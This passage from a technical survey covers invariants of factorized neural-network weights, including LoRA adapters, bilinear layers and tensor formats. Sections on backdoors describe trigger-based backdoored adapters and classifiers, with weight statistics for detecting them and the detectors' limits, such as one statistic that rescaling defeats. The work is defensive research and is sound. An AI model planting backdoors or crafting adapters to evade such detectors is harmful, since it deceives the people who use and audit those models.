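| Plain network, raw factors | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| Convolutional network, raw factors | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.895 | 0.754 |
| Vision transformer, raw factors | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.922 | 0.713 |
| GL-net | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.928 | 0.942 |
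| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.990 | 0.954 |

Han and colleagues conclude that raw-factor encoders recover some information about the training data. By the measure in the table, only the convolutional network on CelebA clearly does. GL-net and W2T perform almost equally on CelebA, so the choice between these two remedies matters little there.

On GoEmotions, every method performs poorly. GL-net does no better than guessing, even though its input is gauge-invariant. W2T does somewhat better, but its F1 score averaged over the 28 emotions is only 5.7 percent. A single text may leave too little trace of its emotion in the weights, or 20,000 examples may be too few to learn to detect it, and removing the gauge ambiguity doesn't help with either problem.

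W2T also worked on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training only on adapters for version 1.4. It scored 0.892 on the celebrity attributes, compared with 0.893 for a predictor trained on version 1.5 adapters. The two base models are closely related, so their layers probably use nearly the same coordinates.

### When raw factors do well

Raw factors do predict accuracy on ARC-Easy, with linear correlations near 0.9 for two of the three encoders. The vision transformer has a smaller root-mean-square error than GL-net (1.76 percentage points against 1.90) but a lower rank correlation (0.713 against 0.942). A few adapters with very low accuracy can produce a high linear correlation, so the raw encoders may mostly separate failed training runs from the rest and order the rest poorly.

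Such runs could be easy to recognize without resolving the gauge. B starts at zero and the learning rate varied by a factor of 60 across the collection, so the size of B partly reflects how much training took place. This clue depends on all the adapters coming from one recipe.

Another possible explanation is that the adapters shared an initialization. The first step of plain gradient descent gives B = −ηZA₀ᵀ, where A₀ is the initial A and Z is the gradient with respect to the product. If every adapter starts from the same A₀, B depends on Z in the same way for all of them, so an encoder can compare the entries of B directly. This relation differs between adapters that are initialized independently.

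Independent initializations also randomize the signs of the factors. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, updates each weight separately, so flipping the sign of a row of A₀ flips that row of A and the matching column of B after training. At rank 8, this gives 256 equally likely sign patterns for each weight matrix.

Putterman and colleagues say they varied the initialization in all three of their collections, and their raw encoder explained only 10.7 percent of the variance in accuracy on science questions. Han and colleagues do not say whether their adapters shared an initialization or a random seed. The near-chance results on CelebA suggest that the image adapters had independent initializations, but the ARC-Easy results are consistent with either shared or independent ones. Retraining some test adapters from a new A₀ would show how much the raw predictions depend on a shared initialization.

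A retrieval test complicates the comparison further. Han and colleagues used the encoders trained on ARC-Easy, without further training, to search 1,296 adapters for those trained on the same task as a query adapter. They also ranked the adapters by the cosine similarity between their raw weights and the query's. A ranking scores 100 if its first ten results are all correct. A random ranking would score about 25, since each of the four tasks supplies about a quarter of the adapters.

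| Method | Science questions | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw weights | 39.9 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 24.4 |
| Plain network, raw factors | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
| GL-net | 77.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.4 |
| W2T | 99.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 88.0 |

W2T has the best average, but on GSM8K it is at chance and the raw cosine beats it. The canonical form may still contain the information needed to identify a mathematics adapter, since the encoder learned to predict accuracy on science questions and may have discarded it. Comparing untrained methods would be fairer, and the natural choice is the cosine between products, which Han and colleagues do not report. The raw cosine could also succeed without a shared initialization. With random signs its average is zero, but adapters for the same task can still have larger positive and negative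 values, so some of them rank near the top.

### Removing the canonical form

Han and colleagues removed parts of W2T one at a time on CelebA. Replacing the decomposition with flattened raw factors lowered the results to near the level of the raw-factor encoders, and removing either transformer lowered them much less. They conclude that the canonical form is the main source of W2T's advantage. However, flattening also removes the division into components, each with its own input and output direction. A stricter test would keep one token per component, built from a column of B and the matching row of A. The alignment experiment by Putterman and colleagues isolates the effect of the gauge better.

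Han and colleagues also applied random gauge transformations of increasing strength to finished adapters, with 30 draws at each strength. W2T's internal representation and predictions changed little with the canonical form but sharply without it. The stability with the canonical form mainly confirms that the code works, because equivalent factors have the same decomposition up to signs, ties and rounding. The changes without it are more informative, because they show that the raw encoder's predictions depended on how the weights were factored. Software that rebalances or re-factorizes adapters before storing them could therefore change such predictions without changing any adapter's behavior.

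### Detecting backdoors from weights

A backdoored adapter behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. Someone who downloads the adapter does not know the trigger, so testing its behavior may not reveal the backdoor. Several studies have looked for signs of a backdoor in the weights instead.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics of BA for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

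- the largest singular value,
- the Frobenius norm,
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum,
- the entropy of the singular values,
- the kurtosis of the entries of BA, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

All five are gauge-invariant. The first four depend only on the singular values, but kurtosis also depends on the singular directions and on the coordinates in which the layer stores its weights.

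For each of three base models, a simple classifier fitted to 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters made no mistakes on a test set of 50 of each. With only 50 benign test adapters, that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a repository with 100,000 benign adapters, that rate could mean nearly 6,000 false alarms.

The test conditions were also fairly close to the training conditions. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight tasks used for fitting, and the test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger. Each base model needed its own classifier. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not try to evade the detector.

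The best statistic differed by model. When each statistic was used alone and averaged over the four matrices, the share of the largest singular value scored highest for Qwen (0.832), entropy for Gemma (0.823) and kurtosis for Llama (0.979). Guessing would score 0.5. That kurtosis scored highest for Llama suggests that the singular values alone miss part of the signal in that model.

In Llama, the leading singular direction sometimes showed what the backdoor does. The researchers made a word list from this direction and looked for the attacker's chosen response among the top 20 entries. The response first appeared at position 4.75 on average for the strongest backdoors and 20.35 for the weakest, with a missing response counted as 21. An analyst can therefore detect a weak backdoor without being able to tell what it does.

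In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested 19 weight statistics that combine measurements from all the modified matrices. Most are functions of BA, but some use the logarithm of ‖B‖_F/‖A‖_F. Multiplying B by c and dividing A by c adds 2 log c to this logarithm without changing the adapter, so these statistics depend on the gauge. The next table shows how well four of the 19 statistics distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones.

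| Statistic | Gauge-invariant | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 backdoored) | Qwen 7B (4 and 19) | Llama 1B (3 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of product norms across matrices | yes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average product norm | yes | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy of singular values | yes | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Average log-ratio of factor norms | no | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |

The factor ratio never beats the best invariant statistic. It is also unsafe to rely on, because anyone can set it to any value by rescaling the factors.

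The perfect scores are based on very few clean adapters. In Qwen 1.5B, the threshold that gives no false alarms is the highest value among four clean adapters. If a fifth comes from the same distribution, it has a one in five chance of exceeding that value. With three adapters of each kind, as in Llama, an uninformative statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so about two of 19 such statistics would do so by luck.

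At 7B, the random seed changed the product norms more than the backdoor did. Lelle attributes this to the initialization, but the same seed also set the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Gauge invariance doesn't remove this variation, because different seeds lead to different products, not just different factorizations of the same product.

Rank also matters, since the threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Comparisons across ranks should at least include the constant α/r in the product, because the network uses (α/r)BA.

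The two studies disagree about which measures best detect backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that measures of concentration in a few singular directions worked better than norms. Lelle found the reverse in Qwen 1.5B and considers the concentration hypothesis decisively rejected, but that conclusion is too strong, because the singular values usually had lower entropy in the backdoored adapters, which is itself a sign of concentration. The studies used different tasks and modified different matrices, so backdoors may not have a single spectral signature.

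### Tracing where an adapter came from

*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* uses the cosine between products to identify the base model, or backbone, on which an adapter was trained. The cosine treats all of an adapter's products as one long vector. The experiments cover 168 adapters, one for each combination of seven separately trained versions of an image-recognition model, eight classification tasks and three training seeds.

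| Backbone | Task | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0.424 |
| same | different | 0.014 |
| different | same | 0.0002 |

The value of 0.424 is high for independent runs. After one step of plain gradient descent, two runs with the same Z and independent Gaussian A₀ would have a cosine of about r/(r + d + 1), or 0.02 for r = 16 and d = 768. Most of the agreement must therefore develop later in training.

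To identify an adapter's backbone, the method compares the adapter with reference adapters from the other two runs and chooses the backbone with the highest average cosine similarity. The next table gives the share of correct answers, which would be one in seven for random guessing.

| Method | References for the same task | References for other tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the products | 100% | 26.2% |
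| Singular values | 100% | 23.8% |
| Cosine between products | 100% | 100% |
| W2T encoder trained on backbones | 100% | 100% |

Norms and singular values identify the backbone only when the task stays the same. The cosine also uses the singular directions, and it identifies the backbone across tasks too. Adapters for the same backbone but different tasks have an average similarity of only 0.014, but this is enough because adapters for different backbones are much less similar. A shared initialization cannot explain this result, since the query and its references always came from runs with different seeds.

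The cosine was also more reliable than W2T at detecting adapters from unknown backbones. It separated them perfectly from those with known backbones, whereas W2T averaged 0.970 and fell to 0.375, worse than guessing, in one of 63 tests.

The differences between backbones also affect behavior. Applying the sum of a task's seven adapters to every backbone gave an average accuracy of 90.06 percent, close to the 90.34 percent reached when each backbone used its own adapter. Leaving a backbone's own adapter out of the sum reduced accuracy to 59.91 percent, about the same as with no adapter. Each backbone therefore benefits almost only from its own adapter, although all seven adapters are for the same task.

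A harder problem is to tell whether a combined adapter contains a particular registered adapter. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* combined two, four or seven adapters, reduced the result to rank 16 and measured its cosine with the registered one. The cosine perfectly separated sums that contained the registered adapter from sums that left it out. But when the researchers replaced the registered adapter with an independently trained one for the same backbone and task, the score fell to 0.779. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected only 52 percent of the sums that contained the registered adapter.

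Unknown mixing weights may explain much of this failure. Suppose all the adapters have norm 1, and the other contributors have weight 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to the registered adapter. In an equal mixture of two, the registered adapter gives a cosine of 0.71 and a typical replacement gives 0.30, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the experiment varied the weight from 0.25 to 2, so a replacement can score higher than a registered adapter. A registered adapter with weight 0.25 in a mixture of seven gives only 0.10, while a replacement with weight 2 in a mixture of two gives 0.38.

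A subspace test could avoid this problem before the sums are reduced to rank 16. If the rows of all the A factors are linearly independent, the column space of the sum contains the column space of every adapter in it, whatever the nonzero weights. The principal angles between a registered adapter's column space and that of the sum would then all be zero, while an independently trained replacement would normally make some of them nonzero. But two rank-16 adapters generally span 32 directions, and reducing their sum to rank 16 keeps only 16, so the test no longer works on the compressed sums.

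## Invariants of bilinear layers and tensor factorizations

Adapters and attention heads multiply two factors. Without its SiLU function, the gated feed-forward layer described earlier becomes a product of three, called a bilinear layer,

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L and R each map the input to m hidden units and D maps the hidden units to the output. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using such layers because a single array of numbers describes them exactly, even though they are not linear.

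### From three factors to one tensor

That array is a third-order tensor, meaning that its entries have three indices. Output k of the layer is

f_k(x) = Σ_ij T_kij x_i x_j, with T_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj.

T takes the place of the product BA. In a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the factors have 3.1 million entries and T has 134 million.

Let d_h be column h of D, and let l_h and r_h be row h of L and of R. Hidden unit h adds d_h(l_h·x)(r_h·x) to the output. As in a gated layer, reordering the units leaves the output unchanged. In a bilinear layer, so does multiplying d_h, l_h and r_h by any three numbers whose product is 1, which gives two redundant dimensions per unit, or 2m in total.

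The entrywise product still keeps a general G from canceling. Let D, L and R all be the 2 × 2 identity, so that the layer computes (x₁², x₂²). Now multiply L and R on the left, and D on the right, by

G = 0.71 × [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

which is its own inverse. Between two factors this change would have no effect. Here it turns the output into (0.71(x₁² + x₂²), 1.41x₁x₂).

The tensor still contains something the function does not use. Since x_i x_j = x_j x_i, only the sum T_kij + T_kji matters. Take a layer with one output and one hidden unit, with d = 1, l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2). It computes 2x₁x₂, and so does the layer with l and r exchanged. Their tensors are

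[[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]],

whose cosine is 0. Averaging each with its transpose gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]] both times. This step, called symmetrization, replaces T by S_kij = (T_kij + T_kji)/2.

S is a complete invariant. If q(x) = xᵀSx is one of the outputs, then

(q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y))/2 = xᵀSy,

so the function determines every entry of S.

### When the terms of a sum are unique

The formula for T is a CP decomposition, a sum of m rank-one terms d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ r_h, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of each vector with every entry of the others. Such sums are never unique for matrices of rank 2 or more, and *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) contrasts this sharply with third-order tensors, for which they can be unique.

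The difference comes from the slices of T. Fixing the output k gives the matrix M_k = Σ_h D_kh l_h r_hᵀ, and all these matrices use the same l's and r's with different weights. For example, let

l₁ = (1, 0), l₂ = (1, 1), r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0, 1), d₁ = (1, 2), d₂ = (1, 1).

The two slices are M₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and M₂ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. Each slice alone has infinitely many factorizations, but M₂M₁⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [0, 1]] has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are l₁ and l₂. These are 45 degrees apart, so a singular value decomposition could not return both, because its singular vectors are orthogonal.

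Kruskal's condition says when this works in general. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) defines the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors as the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. Let k_D, k_L and k_R be the Kruskal ranks of the d's, l's and r's. In the form that *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) proves, the terms are unique up to order and scale if

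k_D + k_L + k_R ≥ 2m + 2.

In the example, m = 2 and all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so the condition holds with 6 on both sides. If d₂ were (2, 4), a multiple of d₁, k_D would be 1 and the sum only 5. The second slice would be twice the first, and the ambiguity of a single matrix would return. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (Jacobsson, 2025) states that the right side becomes 2m + p − 1 for tensors with p indices.

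The condition can hold with more terms than dimensions, so features in superposition can sometimes be identified. If all three kinds of vector have n entries, the condition allows up to 1.5n − 1 terms, which is five terms in four dimensions.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) reports that almost all n × n × n tensors have unique decompositions up to roughly n²/3 terms. For n = 512, Kruskal's condition covers at most 767 hidden units, while the newer result covers about 87,000. The exceptions have probability zero when weights are drawn at random, but trained weights are not drawn at random and could be among the exceptions.

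### Identifying hidden units from the function

These theorems start from T, but the function determines only S. Symmetrization turns the term for hidden unit h into d_h ⊗ (l_h r_hᵀ + r_h l_hᵀ)/2, which usually does not have rank one. One can still recover the units under stronger assumptions.

*Claim.* Suppose the m columns of D are linearly independent, and the 2m vectors l₁, …, l_m, r₁, …, r_m are also linearly independent. Then every bilinear layer with m hidden units that computes the same function has the same units, up to order, scale and swapping l_h with r_h.

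*Proof.* Write q_h(x) = (l_h·x)(r_h·x), so that f = Σ d_h q_h, and let f = Σ d′_h q′_h for the other layer.

1. The functions q_h are linearly independent, so the values of f span m dimensions. The m vectors d′_h must span them too, and are therefore independent.
2. Choose u in their span with u·d′_h = 1 and u·d′_g = 0 for every other g. Then q′_h = u·f = Σ_g (u·d_g)q_g.
3. The symmetric matrix of q′_h has rank at most 2. The matrix of the sum has twice as many dimensions as there are nonzero coefficients, because the l's and r's are independent. So exactly one coefficient is nonzero, and q′_h is a multiple of one q_g. Two of the q′ cannot match the same q_g, or the values of f would span fewer than m dimensions.
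4. A product of two linear functions determines both, up to order and scale. ∎

Practical layers usually violate these assumptions because they have more hidden units than outputs, and the factorization can then fail to be unique. For example, with D = (1, 1) and L and R equal to the identity, the layer computes x₁² + x₂², and rotating L and R together does not change this function.

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study a related network in which each hidden unit raises one linear function of the input to the power p. For n_in inputs, m hidden units and n_out outputs, they prove that almost all weights are unique up to order and scale if

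p ≥ (2m − min(n_out, m)) / (min(m, n_in) − 1).

For three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the right side is 2, so squares are enough. With a single output it rises to 3, which agrees with the failure of x₁² + x₂². For 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs it is 7.01, which would require eighth powers. Usevich and colleagues note that stronger theorems can improve their bound, so this number leaves open whether the units of a large layer of squares are ambiguous.

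### Tucker and tensor-train formats

People also store large weights as tensors to save memory, and two common formats are far more ambiguous than a CP decomposition. The Tucker format multiplies a small core tensor C by one factor per index:

T_ijk = Σ_abc C_abc U_ia V_jb W_kc.

One can replace U by UG and multiply the core by G⁻¹ along the index it shares with U, for any invertible G, without changing the tensor. The same holds independently for V and W. A CP decomposition is the special case with a diagonal core. It has little of this freedom because a general G makes the core non-diagonal.

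A tensor train arranges its small tensors, called cores, in a chain. Each core has one outer index and shares an inner index with each neighbor. Multiplying one core by any invertible matrix G along a shared index, and its neighbor by G⁻¹, leaves the full tensor unchanged. *High-dimensional extreme eigenvalue problems* (2026) counts the free parameters by subtracting r_k² for each link of inner dimension r_k. The next table gives such counts for a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor, with three terms for CP and inner dimensions of 3 for the others.

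| Format | Numbers stored | Redundant | What one can read, apart from the tensor itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | 90 | 6 | each term, and each vector up to scale |
| Tucker | 117 | 27 | the column spaces of U, V and W |
| Tensor train | 150 | 18 | the subspaces and singular values at each link |

The methods for two factors carry over to tensor trains. Cutting a link and multiplying out each side gives two matrices B and A, whose product is the tensor T reshaped into a matrix. The singular values and singular subspaces of this matrix are the same for every choice of cores that represents T. In a tensor ring, the chain closes on itself, so cutting one link does not separate it into two parts. *Quotient geometry of tensor ring decomposition* (2026) shows that under a condition called injectivity, two rings still represent the same tensor exactly when invertible matrices on the links relate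 them.

*EinSort* (2026), which stores language-model weights in this way, describes several canonical forms. One uses QR or singular value decompositions to make all cores but one orthogonal. Orthogonality still permits a rotation on every link, so a core's individual columns cannot be interpreted. Singular value decompositions remove this rotation except for signs and ties between singular values, as for adapters. Another form turns a chosen block of each core into the identity, which removes the gauge freedom but makes the remaining entries depend on the chosen block.

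Borsoi and colleagues explain that the ambiguous formats, Tucker and tensor-train, have stable approximation algorithms, whereas computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general and finding the best CP approximation can be an ill-posed problem. An analyst therefore cannot always find CP factors, even when they are uniquely determined.

### Reading a bilinear layer by eigenvectors

For bilinear layers, one can avoid searching for hidden units. Choose an output direction u, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5, and form Q = Σ_k u_k S_k, where S_k is the symmetrized slice for output k. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, so the output along u is

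u·f(x) = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)².

These quantities depend on u and on the inner product of the input space, but not on which D, L and R are used to represent the layer.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this to small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In an earlier study, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), keeping ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Unregularized models had eigenvectors concentrated on rarely used pixels at the edge of the image. A pattern built for those pixels from the weights alone caused misclassifications, which confirms that the eigenvectors affect the output.

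They also trained a classifier on a task with a known rule, which was to answer "true" if an image resembles one particular "1" or its negative. The decomposition returned one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector resembles the target image. One eigenvector is enough because v·x is squared, so the result is large whether v·x is strongly positive or strongly negative.

For language models, the output directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature in a six-layer model responds when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features for negative words, and it promotes positive words. Its Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The activation computed from only these two eigenvalues and their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

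This example also shows how eigenvectors can obscure a simple rule. The product (l·x)(r·x) has the two eigenvalues

(l·r ± |l||r|)/2,

which are equal and opposite if l and r are perpendicular. For 2x₁x₂ they are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The eigenvalues of the negation feature have almost this form. Read one at a time, its eigenvectors are roughly "negation plus negative word" and "negation minus negative word". Read as a pair, they describe the requirement that both be present. Two opposite eigenvalues of similar size are therefore a reason to look for a product.

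Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit by hand, but they also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, its top eigenvector alone gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These results depend on the dictionary as well as the weights. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

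Requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular can combine unrelated patterns, and Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter more when Q has high rank. Subspaces may be more reliable than individual eigenvectors. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained with different structural assumptions learned disjoint dictionaries but recovered stable input subspaces.

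### Tensor similarity

An eigenvector reading describes one layer. To tell whether two networks compute the same function, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a cosine between their symmetrized tensors. For two bilinear layers the inner product is

⟨S, S′⟩ = Σ_kij S_kij S′_kij,

and the similarity is ⟨S, S′⟩ divided by the norms of S and S′. One can compute it from the factors:

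2⟨S, S′⟩ = tr[D((LL′ᵀ ⊙ RR′ᵀ) + (LR′ᵀ ⊙ RL′ᵀ))D′ᵀ].

For the two layers that compute 2x₁x₂ with l and r exchanged, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1 × 4 = 4. The formula also gives 4 when each layer is compared with itself, so the similarity between the two layers is 1. Biases can be included just by adding an input that always equals 1.

The method extends to polynomials of any degree n, whose tensors have n input indices. Symmetrization then averages over all orders of those indices. The main guarantee is that

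similarity = 1 exactly when f = λf′ for some λ > 0.

The cosine similarity of two tensors is 1 only when one is a positive multiple of the other, and symmetric tensors correspond one-to-one to polynomials. The similarity therefore covers every possible input, including triggers that no test set contains, and can be computed without test inputs.

Proportional functions can behave differently once softmax turns their outputs into probabilities. Multiplying all logits by 10 leaves the similarity at 1 but makes the predictions much more confident. Conversely, adding the same polynomial to every logit changes the similarity but not the predictions.

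Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a version that corresponds to average behavior. If the entries of x are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected inner product of two quadratic outputs is

E[f(x)·f′(x)] = Σ_k [2 tr(S_k S′_k) + tr(S_k) tr(S′_k)].

They call this the Gaussian metric. The next table compares the versions on small cases.

| Functions | Cosine of T | Cosine of S | Gaussian metric |
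|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂, with l and r exchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x₁² and x₁² + x₂² | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The Gaussian metric gives x₁² and x₂² a positive similarity because neither output is ever negative. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues guarantee that this metric and the one based on symmetrization alone equal 1 for the same pairs, so the two metrics differ only in how they score functions that are not proportional. The paper nevertheless describes the Gaussian metric as a stricter notion of equivalence than symmetrization alone.

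### Several layers

A stack of bilinear layers is also a polynomial. Its tensor is far too large to write down, but we can still compute the similarity layer by layer. Let H be the matrix inside the trace for the first layer. In the next layer, we replace LL′ᵀ with LHL′ᵀ, change the other three products in the same way, and continue through the remaining layers.

This recursion symmetrizes each layer separately, because symmetrizing over all inputs at once would require the full tensor. The restriction weakens the guarantee. Consider two ways of computing x₁²x₂²:

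- The first network computes x₁² and x₂², then multiplies them.
- The second network computes x₁x₂, then squares it.

In the first layer, every entry of H is 0, so the recursion gives a similarity of 0 for two identical functions. Two deep networks with a similarity of 1 still compute proportional functions, but two with a low similarity may also compute the same function.

### What the experiments found

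The first three experiments used a single bilinear layer, so this problem did not arise. To test forgetting, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. They then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the digit 9 and finally restored it. Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9 from those without it more clearly than the cosine of the weights or linear CKA on the outputs did. Almost all of the change was in the output for 9. When the tensor was restricted to that output, the stage after removal grouped with the stages before 9 was introduced, and both were nearly orthogonal to the stages that included 9.

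The second experiment studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later generalizes. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Comparing checkpoints gave three blocks of similar networks, corresponding to initialization, memorization and the final solution. The weights continued to reorganize after validation accuracy reached 100 percent, and the solution's frequencies settled only near the end of training.

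For the third, the researchers inserted a backdoor into the house-number classifier by stamping a black diamond on 10 percent of the training images and labeling them 9. The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent. The checkpoints form two groups, those from before the attack and those from after it. The next table gives the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them.

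| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity detects the change without the trigger, and restricting it to single outputs identifies the attacker's target. But the comparison requires checkpoints from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have. The table also lacks a control for ordinary continued training, which would show how much of the 0.24 is due to the backdoor.

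The fourth experiment used a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The model has no feed-forward layers, and its attention replaces softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, which makes each layer a polynomial of degree 5. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed distinct blocks with sharp transitions, whereas the existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. How well the model had learned common short word sequences also continued to change through most of training. This is consistent with real changes at the transitions but does not link any block to a mechanism.

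One comparison measure was the similarity of the model's outputs on random Gaussian inputs. According to the theory, it should agree with the Gaussian version of tensor similarity. If, like the other measures, it did not clearly distinguish the later checkpoints, the layer-by-layer calculation probably measures something else in deep models, or the two calculations treat normalization differently.

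A separate test measured how well tensor similarity predicts the similarity of outputs on other kinds of input, using small networks that had to find the second largest of four numbers. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions. It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10, because many weights then had no influence on the answer but still counted in the tensor similarity. Tensor similarity covers all inputs, which helps when looking for rare triggers but is a disadvantage when studying ordinary behavior.

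### The price of polynomial layers

None of this applies exactly to a network with softmax attention, SiLU or ordinary normalization, because its layers are not polynomials. Even the small language model needed a special normalization, which divides every position by a number computed from the first token. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

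Using bilinear layers seems to raise the loss only slightly at small scale. In six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. An existing model can also be converted by gradually flattening its SiLU curve into a straight line. For TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, this raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with ordinary further training on the same 400 million tokens. The conversion changes only the feed-forward layers, so the whole network still can't be described as a polynomial because it uses softmax attention.

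## When an individual factor is worth reading

A product of two factors with rank 2 or more gives no reason to prefer one pair (B, A) over another, unlike a tensor whose rank-one terms are unique. Training still produces one particular pair, and its factors depend partly on the path training took. Interpreting a single factor therefore requires knowing which of its features come from the starting weights, which from the optimizer and which from the data.

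### What gradient flow conserves

Suppose the loss depends on the factors only through BA, and let Z be its gradient with respect to BA. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the factors at the rates

Ḃ = −ZAᵀ and Ȧ = −BᵀZ.

The inner products between the columns of B and those between the rows of A then change at the rates

d(BᵀB)/dt = ḂᵀB + BᵀḂ = −AZᵀB − BᵀZAᵀ,

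d(AAᵀ)/dt = ȦAᵀ + AȦᵀ = −BᵀZAᵀ − AZᵀB.

These rates are equal, so the imbalance Δ = BᵀB − AAᵀ never changes. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same law for adjacent layers in a longer chain of matrices.

The two pairs in the small example at the start have the imbalances

[[−8, 0], [0, 0]] and [[−9, 2], [2, 1]].

Both pairs have the product diag(3, 1, 0), but their imbalances differ, and gradient flow would preserve that difference throughout training. Under gradient flow, Δ depends only on the initial factors, so it contains no information about the training data.

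Because Δ is symmetric, it gives r(r + 1)/2 conserved numbers, while GL(r) has r² dimensions. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to rotations, which do not give conservation laws of this kind, unlike changes of factors that stretch the inner dimension. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that no other independent quantity is conserved. For an attention head with r = 64, the law constrains 2,080 of the 4,096 redundant dimensions and leaves the other 2,016 free.

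Actual training takes finite steps. One step of size η changes Δ by

η²(AZᵀZAᵀ − BᵀZZᵀB).

The terms of order η cancel, so small steps make the imbalance drift slowly. The direction of the drift depends on the noise in the gradients. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies chains of matrices whose product is the identity. Among factorizations with the same product, it finds that stochastic gradient descent favors those in which

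E[AZᵀZAᵀ] = E[BᵀZZᵀB],

where E averages over random batches of data. This is also the condition for the average drift to be zero. If the entries of Z are independent noise of equal variance and the layer has four times as many outputs as inputs, it makes the norm of B twice that of A. A difference in size between trained factors may therefore reflect only the layer's shape.

Momentum also changes the conservation law. For training with momentum, *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives conserved quantities that involve the velocities of the weights and the elapsed time.

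### Weight decay balances the factors

Weight decay with strength λ adds −λB to Ḃ and −λA to Ȧ. The terms containing Z still cancel, leaving

dΔ/dt = −2λΔ, so Δ(t) = e^(−2λt) Δ(0).

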